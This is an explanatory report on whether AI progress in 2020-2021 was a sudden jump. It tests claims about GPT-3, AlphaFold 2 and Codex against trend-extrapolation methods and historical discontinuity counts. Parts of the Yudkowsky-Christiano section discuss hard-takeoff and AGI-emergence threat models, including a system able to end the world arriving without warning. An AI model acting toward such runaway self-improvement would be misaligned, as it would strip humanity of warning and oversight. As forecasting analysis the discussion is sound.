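# Did machine intelligence jump in 2021? Testing claims and forecasts of sudden AI progress

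## What was claimed about 2021

Between May 2020 and November 2021, a few laboratories released artificial intelligence (AI) systems that wrote passable prose, predicted the shapes of proteins, drew pictures from captions and completed computer programs. Some observers concluded that machine intelligence had jumped, and some expected a larger jump within months. Others thought the systems continued a trend of improvement that was already years old. No single text sets out the claim that 2021 was a discontinuity, and people made different versions of it based on different evidence.

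In this report, a discontinuity is a single advance far above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. A change of trend is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a jump in level. Trend continuation is progress within the range the earlier trend predicted, even if it looks impressive.

### The systems in date order

All of these systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training automatically adjusts the parameters using examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text.

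- 28 May 2020, GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, presented a language model from the company OpenAI with 175 billion parameters. It could attempt a new task, such as translation or three-digit arithmetic, from an instruction and a few worked examples, with no further training.
- 30 November 2020, AlphaFold 2. DeepMind, in *AlphaFold* (2020), announced a system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, with an average error of about the width of an atom.
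- 5 January 2021, DALL·E and CLIP. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021) introduced a 12-billion-parameter relative of GPT-3 that generates images from captions. OpenAI's *CLIP* introduced a companion network that sorts images into categories when a user supplies only the categories' names.
- January 2021, Switch Transformer. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, described Google language models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, only a fraction of which work on any given piece of text.
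- 1 June 2021, Wu Dao 2.0. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched a model for text and images with 1.75 trillion parameters, which it billed as the largest ever, as Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported.
- 29 June 2021, Copilot. GitHub (2021), the code-hosting company, opened a limited preview of a tool that suggests lines and whole functions as a programmer types.
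- July 2021, Codex. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described the OpenAI model family behind Copilot, which writes short programs from plain-English descriptions.
- 18 November 2021, the GPT-3 API. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for the interface through which outside developers connect their software to GPT-3.

Two of the systems people most often cite for 2021 therefore date from 2020, and the last entry mainly widened access to a model that was eighteen months old. The announcements also included limits that later retellings tend to omit. GPT-3 did poorly on some reading-comprehension tests. DALL·E often failed when a user reworded a caption, and the sample images OpenAI displayed were the best 32 of 512 attempts, as ranked by CLIP.

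### How people described the year

Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI consultant who also works with gifted children, gave the fullest statement at the time that something extraordinary had happened. In *The sky is on fire*, published that December, Thompson (2021) wrote that AI had been "exploding in the past 18 months" and called 2021 "the most prolific year to date". His main evidence was a calendar of model releases, with several state-of-the-art results in every month. He also cited a Google method that lays out a microchip in under six hours, a claim that GPT-3 beat the average college applicant by 15% on SAT questions, and hours of his own conversation with a chatbot built on GPT-3. He expected 2022 to bring "further profound explosions".

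The trade press reached a similar verdict in a similar way. VentureBeat (2021) called 2021 a breakthrough year for AI and reviewed it month by month, mixing model launches with product news, draft regulation and funding rounds. It listed AlphaFold 2 under July 2021, eight months after DeepMind announced it. In 2021 DeepMind released an open-source version, as the newsletter The Batch noted in *Top AI Stories of 2021* (2021). VentureBeat compared 2021 with the previous year only on investment. The number of deals fell from 2,450 to 2,384, while the capital invested almost doubled, to $68 billion.

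Individual systems drew stronger language. Scientific American, in *DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, reported a "gargantuan leap". Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's announcement that the result had come decades before many in the field would have predicted. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, wrote that the most common reaction to Copilot among developers inside the company was "the head exploding emoji", according to Visual Studio Magazine (2021). Ramakrishnan's claim about what the field expected could be checked against older forecasts. The reaction Friedman described is weaker evidence of a jump, because people can be surprised by a system when they have not been following the field.

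Specialists who looked closely at GPT-3 were often surprised by its abilities but also saw them as part of a trend. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), an annual survey of the field, described the model's ability to pick up tasks from a few examples as surprising and mostly absent in GPT-2, a predecessor over 100 times smaller. It also reproduced a chart in which average accuracy over 42 tests rises with model size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarised an expert workshop where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came from scale alone. Several expected the pattern to continue in still larger models.

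In September, Fortune published a much less enthusiastic assessment, *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter*, in which Vanian (2021) wrote, "In 2021, however, A.I. still has a long way to go." The article covered a new report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), in which a panel of academics compared the state of the field with their 2016 assessment. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University and co-author of the report, told Fortune that hype had been about as high as ever five years earlier and that the field had since avoided an "A.I. winter", a collapse in funding after disappointed hopes. Vanian credited recent language systems with real gains but added that they could not reason.

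Thompson and Vanian even used the same example, driverless cars. Thompson cited the driverless Waymo car he could summon in Phoenix as a sign of how far AI had come. Vanian thought AI still had a long way to go, since driverless cars were only on trial in a limited number of cities. They could agree on every fact about the cars and still disagree about progress, because only Vanian was comparing 2021 with what people had hoped for in 2016.

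### Why a list of releases cannot show a jump

A jump is the difference between an observed value and the value expected from earlier progress. Thompson's calendar gives neither value. Its entries share no common measure, so nobody can use them to calculate how much AI improved between January and December. "Most prolific" implies a count, but he gives no count for 2019 or 2020 for comparison, and he describes the calendar as a selection of highlights.

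Even a careful count of releases would mostly measure how many groups were building models. In June 2021, VentureBeat reported that groups in Russia, France and South Korea were developing their own GPT-3-style systems, some of them smaller than the original. The AI policy specialist Jack Clark called this "model diffusion". Each such system can add to the count without doing anything that GPT-3 could not.

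Parameter count is a better measure because it can be compared with earlier years. The Batch traced the record since 2018 from 110 million parameters in BERT to 1.5 billion in GPT-2, 8.3 billion in MegatronLM, 17 billion in Turing-NLG and 175 billion in GPT-3, and then to the totals of Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0. The successive steps multiply the count by roughly 14, 6, 2, 10, 9 and 1.1. The big step of 2021 was smaller than two of the earlier steps, although a proper comparison would also account for the time between releases. The totals are also hard to compare because Fedus and colleagues designed their network to send each piece of text through one of many "expert" sub-networks, so adding experts raises the parameter count while the computation per example stays constant. Engadget, in *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*, described a related design behind Wu Dao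 2.0. The Batch noted that at the end of 2021, models with at most hundreds of billions of parameters still led the language rankings.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, avoids this problem. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For a network that uses all its parameters on every input, a common estimate is six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. However, compute is an input to training and by itself is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. DeepMind described the compute used for AlphaFold 2 as relatively modest compared with that of most large models at the time.

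Researchers measure what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released along with Codex, has 164 hand-written programming problems, and a program counts as correct only if it passes a set of automatic tests. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8%, GPT-J (an open model from other developers) solved 11.4%, and GPT-3 solved none. The rise from 0 to 28.8% may have been a jump, but the benchmark was new, so there were no earlier scores from which to draw a trend. The score also depends on how many attempts are allowed. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2% of the problems.

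For language models there is an older measure, perplexity, which tells how badly a model predicts text; lower is better. Take the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next, p₁ to p_N. Perplexity is then

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Brown and colleagues measured a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a text collection older than the modern web. The previous best was 35.8. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 20 tokens would score 20, so GPT-3 typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 1 in 20, up from about 1 in 36 for the previous best model.

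Whether that is a jump depends on the trend, meaning the path of the earlier values extended forward with some allowance for error, and on whether that trend is plotted against compute or time. Brown and colleagues plotted prediction error (the logarithm of perplexity) against training compute, extended the earlier curve by a factor of a hundred, and found "only a slight (if any) departure" from it. By that measure, GPT-3 was almost exactly on trend. But a discontinuity is measured against time, and a laboratory that suddenly spends far more than anyone before it can stay on the compute curve and still reach a given score years earlier than past progress would predict.

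The last tool is the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. Two of the six steps in The Batch's list were tenfold or more, which gives a crude base rate of one in three for the next record-holder making a step that large. A rumoured 100-trillion-parameter successor to GPT-3 would have been a 57-fold step over Wu Dao 2.0, and none of the six steps came close to that. Six cases from one newsletter are weak evidence, but a forecaster can use them as a starting point.

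### Four claims under one name

The claim that 2021 was a discontinuity may mean (a) that some measure of ability jumped to a new level, (b) that the rate of progress rose and stayed higher, (c) that people suddenly used AI far more, or (d) that something much larger was about to arrive. Thompson's retrospective contains all four claims without distinguishing them. They should be assessed separately because different observations would count against each.

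Testing claim (a) requires a named measure with results from before the event. The claim fails on that measure if the new result falls within the range the earlier trend predicted for that date. AlphaFold 2 is a good candidate for a test because it entered CASP, a blind protein-prediction contest that has run every two years since 1994. HumanEval is a poor candidate for the reason already given. A jump in predicting protein shapes would not be evidence that programs had suddenly got better at other tasks, such as writing prose.

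Nobody could have established (b) in December 2021, because confirming a lasting change requires later data. Claim (b) is false if progress after 2021 ran at the same pace as before 2020. Either claim could be true without the other, because a measure can step up once and then keep rising at its old rate, or its rate can increase with no visible step.

Claim (c) is as much about people and access as machines. Thompson's figure for GPT-3's output, 3.1 million words a minute, is a per-minute conversion of the daily average given in March in OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). A single average cannot show growth, let alone a jump. If usage stayed on its earlier growth path, that would count against the claim. A surge right after a company widened access might reflect only the new access, not any new ability. Axios, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021),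 took the end of the waiting list as a sign that OpenAI thought the program was safe enough, and could be monitored well enough, for wider release.

Claims of type (d) can be tested by waiting, provided that the forecaster named an event and a deadline. If the event has not happened by the deadline, the forecast was wrong, whatever one thinks of the systems that inspired it. Thompson's forecast of "further profound explosions" gives a year but does not specify a recognisable event. The rumour in The Batch gives a size but no date. A testable forecast would be, for example, that some laboratory will publish a language model trained with at least ten times GPT-3's compute by 31 December 2022.

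## Three readings of the same events

People who agreed about what GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and Codex could do still drew different conclusions because they had different ideas of how technology advances. Some saw a break from the past, some saw the continuity of an old trend, and some saw a threshold, where the measured quantities rose smoothly and the systems at some point became useful. Most of the arguments come from a small circle of writers on AI risk, who cared about these systems mainly as clues to the way far more capable AI would arrive.

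### Something broke

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern made the most detailed case that GPT-3 was new in kind. Gwern compared it with GPT-2, a much smaller model that OpenAI had released a year earlier, which had learned some common language tasks, such as summarising. GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from its prompt, the text a user gives it. Gwern called this ability "qualitatively distinct" from knowing more facts, since the model had in effect learned how to learn.

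The next step in the argument is that scale alone produced the change. GPT-3's design dated from early 2018, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text. Nobody had built in a component for learning from examples. If size was the only large difference, then size explains the new ability, and still larger models should bring more new abilities. This is the strong form of the scaling hypothesis, which predicts that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour that nobody designed. Gwern contrasted it with a weaker view, which he attributed to DeepMind, that researchers must still invent the parts of an intelligent system one by one and can then enlarge each part.

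Gwern explains why size should matter so much by looking at what a model has to learn to predict text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to specify each character. Learning how often letters and spaces occur cuts this to about 5 bits. Learning to choose between "he" and "she" saves less than 0.02 bits per character because the choice seldom comes up, but any reader would notice the mistake. The last small gains in prediction therefore depend on facts, logic and common sense, so a modest fall in average error can accompany a large change in what a model can do. The change might also be abrupt. A network can memorise a few thousand sums more easily than it can learn to add, but with enough sums in the training text, learning the general rule becomes easier than memorising them.

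The error curve was smooth all the same. Gwern used a formula from the GPT-3 paper in which prediction error L depends on training compute C:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

Here C is in petaflop/s-days, each about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A thousand times more compute multiplies the error by 1,000^(−0.048), or about 0.72, a drop of about 28%. Gwern could calculate that drop for a future model but could not predict which abilities would come with it. He asked whether anyone had made a quantitative prediction that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

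He saw a leap in what people could get the model to do, which he thought was "largely missed by the standard NLP benchmarks", the usual tests for natural language processing. He did not claim an abrupt change in the scaling curve. Results from other large models had made him suspect that the gains from scale were fading, and he was struck that "the scaling curves still are not bending".

Gwern also argued that much larger models were affordable. He estimated that training GPT-3 cost around $5 million and that training a model with trillions of parameters would cost perhaps $10 million to $100 million. He called this a hardware overhang, meaning that people could already build much stronger systems with existing money and hardware but had not done so. This is the closest his essay comes to forecasting something larger, though he set no date and doubted that many organisations would change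 course.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, held the more general view that technology often breaks from trend. He defended it in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate held that September with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI. He argued mainly that a small change in design can produce a very large change in results. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI technology, he said, but broke the trend in Go performance. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each fission sets off an average of 0.999 others but grows if it sets off 1.001. He added that nobody, a year before Bitcoin, had run a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world.

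Yudkowsky put the recent AI systems in the same class. AlphaFold 2 shocked protein researchers who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold. With GPT-3, a set of abilities seemed to "simultaneously click".

These examples show that trend breaks happen, but they are a poor guide to how often, because Yudkowsky picked them to make his point and did not count the technologies that improved gradually. Each example also has its own measure of progress, and he declined to name one for AI as a whole. When Christiano suggested tracking the field's rate of progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" His rough feeling was that progress had been faster in 2015–2017 than in 2018–2020, so he was not claiming that the whole field had sped up with GPT-3.

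The break reading cannot be tested until somebody specifies a measure, preferably before the next result comes in. Gwern suggested that researchers build a benchmark for flexible text abilities, perhaps modelled on ARC, François Chollet's collection of visual reasoning puzzles. They could then run GPT-2 and older models on it to supply the missing historical scores. But if they chose tasks because GPT-3 had impressed them on those tasks, the benchmark would be biased towards finding a jump.

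Comparing only two models so far apart in size would also make an ability that grew steadily across the sizes in between look as if it had appeared all at once. The AI Index's chart of accuracy against model size suggests at least some gradual growth, though an average can hide a sudden gain on a single test.

### The trend continued

The best-known argument for continuity is older than GPT-3. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. If the full version would be enormously valuable, a slightly worse one would still be very valuable, so people have strong reasons to build and use it. The essay revived and extended arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008 (Astral Codex Ten, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano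 On AI Takeoff Speeds*).

In the 2021 debate, Christiano added the premise that teams competing at the frontier of a valuable technology have already taken the easy gains, so a single project can seldom pull far ahead. A project may well go from failure to success overnight when someone fixes a crucial fault, but that will rarely set a new record, because the record-holders fixed the same fault some time ago.

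Christiano called the result a slow takeoff, a misleading name for what he expected. His criterion was that world output would double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubled. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% the essay took as the current rate. The continuity reading therefore allows enormous change, as long as large effects come first.

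Christiano also allowed for exceptions, because he thought fast progress was easier in areas where people had not yet spent much money. In Go, an individual programmer could hold the record among programs until a large laboratory moved in with AlphaGo. Even so, he estimated that the resulting jump equalled only a few years of progress. He guessed that Go ratings would look fairly regular after adjusting for research spending, though he admitted that he did not know the history in detail. He also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending on AI leapt from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in one year.

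Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about Codex. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was "unquestionably a radically better tech demo" than earlier coding assistants, but did not think its value had jumped. He argued that companies tend to release the first version of a product somewhat before it would be a big deal, then improve it gradually. He tentatively guessed that annual income from Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million, then double every year. He expected any visible jumps to mostly reflect when companies chose to release products.

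Yudkowsky accepted that precursors nearly always exist but denied that they have to matter. He replied that a slightly worse AI might exist in a laboratory without producing the results that persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. He also expected regulation and slow adoption to limit early systems' effect on the economy, so world output could stay on trend, giving no warning, until a system able to end the world arrived.

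Historical counts offer some support for Christiano, though people disagree about them. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that single advances worth more than about ten years of past progress seem rare on "natural and desirable metrics". But a commenter in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* looked at 50 technologies and found a base rate of big discontinuities much higher than the 5% that others in the discussion had used. The commenter later marked one of the leading examples, the printing press, as probably wrong. The two results could both be right, because a technology with many measures has many chances to jump, which makes the rate per technology higher than the rate per measure.

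Anyone who holds the continuity reading has to say which measures it covers. Christiano's argument covers measures that people value and compete to improve. Asked about AlphaFold 2, he said he had no idea what it was good for or how many people were working on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. This means AlphaFold 2 could have been a very large discontinuity without counting against his argument. If every jump is found afterwards to have happened in a neglected field, the argument can never fail. Listing the well-funded, contested measures first, then checking whether they jump, would avoid this problem.

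Language modelling in 2020 is an awkward case for such a list. Several companies appeared to be competing to build larger models, but some months after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern challenged readers to name even one new model that used all its parameters on every input and was as large as Turing-NLG, which was a tenth of GPT-3's size. If there was none, fewer companies were competing to build the largest models than Christiano's argument requires.

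### The measures were smooth and the usefulness was not

The threshold reading came up in online arguments about whether anyone could have predicted GPT-3. One participant pointed out that the model's perplexity lay near a straight-line trend, although how near is disputed. Another accepted the trend but objected that such straight lines are "in the wrong variables". People care about, for instance, whether anybody will pay for a language model. Income from language models could stay at zero for years while perplexity steadily improved, and then rise sharply. Forecasting that rise from the perplexity trend would require knowing in advance what perplexity makes a model worth paying for.

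The same commenter gave Go as an example of a forecast that would meet this standard. Go players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is the program's rating minus the professional's. Suppose that a program starts 400 points below a professional and gains 200 points every year.

| Year | Rating difference | Chance of winning one game | Chance of winning a five-game match |
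|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | +200 | 76% | 91% |
| 4 | +400 | 91% | 99% |

The program's rating rises by the same amount each year, while the program goes from losing nearly every match to winning nearly every one. Someone who watched only the match results would report a sudden breakthrough around year 2, even though anyone with the ratings and the formula could have forecast it in year 0.

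In Go, the formula links the quantity that changes smoothly to the one people notice. Nobody had a comparable formula for using perplexity to predict income, or whether programmers would find a tool worth using. The threshold reading therefore helps explain why GPT-3 could be on trend and still surprise people, but it is little help in forecasting the next surprise.

A related reply addresses the claim that discontinuities are rare. That claim normally concerns one measure at a time, but a jump on any strategically significant dimension, such as reasoning, common sense or writing code, would matter. If each of 20 independent measures had a 5% chance of a large jump, the chance of at least one jump would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Measures of AI tend to move together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The person who made this reply did not think that GPT-3 had jumped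 on any such dimension. The same arithmetic also weakens the case for calling 2021 special, because if a jump somewhere is likely anyway, finding one after searching many measures is weak evidence of anything unusual.

Critics of the threshold reading raised two further objections. First, every product that reaches the market goes from no revenue to some, even products that developed gradually, so a start from zero is unremarkable. Second, it is a little suspicious if the quantity that jumps is always the one that is hard to measure.

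Arithmetic partly answers the suspicion, because anyone can check the sums. Model sizes also rose in large steps, so an ability that grows gradually with size could go from poor to fairly good between one release and the next. But Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* explains that the scoring alone can create an apparent leap if an answer that is off by one digit gets no more credit than a wild guess.

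The more serious danger is that people choose the threshold after seeing which system passed it. Codex shows how easily this could happen. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed it on the same evening and could not agree whether it had passed the threshold. Yudkowsky had not tried it but noticed that some programmers online seemed to think it was useful, while Christiano said it was "still not useful". A testable threshold would have to be a number fixed beforehand, such as the share of programmers who keep paying for a coding assistant after a free trial, with a reason to expect the effects to change at that number.

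### A jump to capable AI and an explosion after it

Arguments about GPT-3 tended to turn into arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work about as well as people can. People then confuse two hypotheses, which the researcher Ben Garfinkel named in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). The first, sudden emergence, is that AI systems remain mostly inconsequential until a jump to extremely capable ones. Issawiki's *Sudden emergence* paraphrases it as "a discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI". The second, explosive aftermath, is that once the first highly capable system exists, AI improves extremely rapidly to superintelligence (Issawiki, *Explosive aftermath*). People use "hard takeoff" for either, often without making clear which they mean.

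A person can accept one hypothesis and reject the other. Christiano rejected sudden emergence, but in the debate with Yudkowsky he described a period in which AI doubles the speed of all AI research, then perhaps doubles it again after six months, and again after another three. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months, and any number of doublings would fit into a year. Real bottlenecks would presumably stop the series early, but he was still describing explosive growth in which each stage grows out of the one before and no advance is far above the trend. Conversely, the first AGI might appear abruptly and then improve slowly, for example because better versions needed computers that nobody had built yet.

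The systems of 2020 and 2021 are mainly evidence about whether AGI would emerge suddenly. If GPT-3 was a real break from the trend, it is a small-scale precedent for the kind of jump that might produce AGI. If it was on trend, it is modest evidence against such a jump. In either case, we would learn little about whether progress would be explosive afterward, because that depends on how well AI can improve AI.

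The nearest thing to evidence on that question was AI that helps design AI chips, like the Google layout method that Thompson cited in his retrospective. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program would meet Christiano's condition if it laid out a chip and so let researchers write a paper in half the time. Christiano said it would do so only if the whole field's output doubled, after allowing for all the usual bottlenecks. Nobody in 2021 claimed an effect close to that size.

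### Where the readings part

Some of the disagreement is about what to expect from AGI, and no fact about 2021 could settle it. The rest comes down to questions with answers:

- Should we plot progress against time or against money and compute? Time is the better choice for anyone who wants to know how many years of warning there would be, even when a burst of spending explains the gain.
- How often do measures jump when many well-funded teams compete on them? A high rate would undermine Christiano's argument even if most of Yudkowsky's examples came from neglected fields.
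- Was there a slightly worse predecessor, and did anyone use it? The continuity reading needs both. Yudkowsky's position allows for the predecessor and expects that it often made little difference.
- Could anyone have named the useful level of performance in advance? For Go the answer is yes. For prose and computer code in 2020, nobody seems to have done it.

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to turn their disagreement into a bet. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano might win if income from Codex followed a smooth exponential curve, and that he himself might win if it looked jumpier. Christiano objected that programmers could be slow to adopt a tool even if its abilities had jumped. Yudkowsky objected that competition could hold down a company's income while the value to its customers rose sharply. They found no way to quantify "jumpier", and a later pair of forecasts about the mathematics olympiad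 was the closest they came to a direct test.

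## How large the jump was, and on which measure

Yudkowsky and Christiano could not quantify "jumpier", although the research group AI Impacts had already published a unit that partly measures this. It gives the size of a jump in years ahead of trend, meaning the extra years that progress at its earlier rate would have needed to produce the same gain. This allows jumps in ships, explosives and language models to be compared on one scale. The unit is less objective than it looks because the person calculating it has to choose a measure and a past rate, and for AlphaFold 2 those choices change the answer more than tenfold.

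### Counting years ahead of trend

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a procedure that comes down to five steps:

1. Choose a measure with a history of past records, such as the weight of cotton one worker can clean in a day.
2. Decide whether the earlier records rise along a straight line or exponentially, that is, by a constant percentage each year.
3. Take the average yearly rate between the first and last of those records.
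4. Extend the last record at that rate to the date of the new one. This gives the expected value.
5. Subtract the expected value from the new record and divide the excess by the yearly rate.

For a straight-line trend,

years ahead = (y_new − y_last − r × T) / r,

where r is the yearly rate and T is the number of years between the last record and the new one. Suppose that the last record, five years ago, was 600 units and that progress had been running at 2 units a year. The expected value today is 610. A new record of 800 exceeds it by 190 units, which is 95 years of progress.

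For an exponential trend, the researcher takes the logarithm of every record first, so that a doubling always counts as the same amount of progress:

years ahead = ln(y_new / y_last) / g − T,

where g is the average yearly rise in the logarithm.

The number of years by which an advance beats the earlier trend can depend on whether that trend is treated as linear or exponential. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere applied both formulas to the record time for travelling around the Earth. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 cut the record by 31 hours. Aircraft had been cutting it by about six hours a year, so Gagarin was one year ahead of the linear trend. His time was also about one-eighteenth of the previous record, and because earlier flights had been cutting the record by only roughly 9% a year, he was 27.5 years ahead of the exponential trend. The linear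 trend is the worse choice here because it would soon have predicted negative travel times.

AI Impacts tends to fit an exponential curve when the shape of a trend is unclear. When a trend speeds up, its researchers usually wait for two surprising records in a row before they treat the faster pace as the new trend. They call a jump "substantial" at ten years of progress and "large" at a hundred. They call it "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, the new record falls clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend. This test matters because, when past records are few and scattered, even an unsurprising new record can be measured as a thousand-year jump.

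### What the historical counts can support

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020) covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends contain a total of 88 jumps of ten years or more. Thirty-nine of these jumps are of a hundred years or more, but only 14 jumps are both large and robust. An earlier version of the page lists 68 jumps in 17 trends, and Grace (2020), who summarised the findings for AI Impacts in April 2020, counted 37 trends examined rather than 38.

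Nuclear weapons were one of the largest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per unit of weight, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress at once.

In other cases, the size of the jump depends heavily on the measure. In 1919, two pilots made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a converted bomber. AI Impacts counts that flight as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean, but it finds no jump of even ten years in the airspeed record before 1956. Grace explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster but could not cross the Atlantic non-stop until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The first crossing therefore added years of gradual gains in speed to the transatlantic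 record all at once.

The past rate can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But those ships had been growing along a steeper curve, a hyperbola that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Sempere instead measured the time until somebody built a longer ship, in 1899, and got about 40 years.

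These counts are not base rates for an arbitrary technology, because AI Impacts sought out trends with jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people for abrupt changes, offering a bounty for examples and searching online for graphs with sudden jumps, then preferred measures that seemed likely to contain one. The researchers describe the result as at most "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. Even in this skewed sample, only about 1.4% of new records were large, robust jumps. This figure is a useful complement to the count of 20 trends out of 38, because a trend can run for centuries and have many chances to jump.

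### Sempere's attempt at a prior

Sempere, the commenter whose count across 50 technologies seemed to contradict Christiano, wanted a prior, meaning a probability to start from before looking at the details of a case. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took the 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He judged that 19 had plausibly jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust jump, which gave him 4 out of 50, or roughly 10%.

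For the technologies with a big jump, leaving out printing, he found that the average wait before the jump was 88 years, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that came later. This suggests that a technology that jumps at all has about a 1% chance of doing so in a given year if it has not jumped yet. Multiplying this by the share of technologies that jump gives about 0.1% a year for a technology about which one knows nothing else.

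*Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) has better sampling than AI Impacts' work but worse measurement. Sempere read mostly encyclopedia entries and used his own judgement. He rated the jump in aviation as big because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is an opinion about the inventors, and he gave no measure of flight or past rate of progress. He acknowledged that someone with his interests might see too many jumps.

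AI Impacts replied that the two projects had counted different things. It had found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends that already looked like strong candidates, whereas Sempere's 24% is closer to the share of all technologies that look like strong candidates. If so, the two figures should be multiplied, which gives about 8% (0.24 × 0.32), the same figure Sempere had reached by guessing. AI Impacts also warned that a category as broad as robotics contains many technologies and so has more chances to include a jump. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of his broad categories and the same share of his narrower ones.

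For AI, he raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large and robust jump at some time, with perhaps a 2% chance each year if one was coming. He said the adjustment was not principled. He made it partly because GPT-3 might itself have been a discontinuity, so the adjusted figure is not independent evidence about GPT-3. The unadjusted prior makes a century-scale jump in any given year very unlikely, but it does not cover jumps of two or five years, which neither project counted. The AI systems people cite mostly fall in that range.

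### AlexNet and computer chess

AI Impacts had examined two earlier AI advances. One was AlexNet, a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4% of the images, while no entrant in the two previous contests had an error rate below 25%. Many people date the modern boom in neural networks from that result.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate. But cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so the page also uses two scales that give more weight to gains at low error rates. AlexNet was four years ahead on the logarithm of the error and six years ahead on one divided by the error. All three figures use a trend based on only two earlier contests, so the jump could hardly have qualified as robust,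 whatever its size.

Computer chess has a much longer record. A Swedish association has rated programs since the 1980s, and the best rating jumped in 2007 by the equivalent of "a bit over five years" of earlier progress, according to AI Impacts. AI Impacts found no jump equivalent to ten years of progress in the ratings between 1984 and 2018.

AlexNet shows that a jump can be small when measured in years of past progress and still have large consequences. It also shows why recent AI seldom scores high on this measure, since each year of progress in a fast-improving field is already a big step. In the discussion of Sempere's prior, one participant imagined a secret project that spends $1 trillion on an AI system, ten thousand times the roughly $100 million spent by the largest known projects. The participant estimated that this project would be slightly under four years ahead of trend, given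 how fast training compute had recently been growing.

### GPT-3 on Penn Treebank

Brown and colleagues report a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3 on Penn Treebank, against a previous best of 35.8. That is an improvement in log perplexity of ln(35.8 / 20.5), or 0.56. If we assume the two results were 1.25 years apart, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, the size of the jump depends only on how fast perplexity had been falling before.

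| Earlier yearly fall in perplexity | Years GPT-3 was ahead of trend |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9.6 |
| 10% | 4.0 |
| 15% | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 0.3 |

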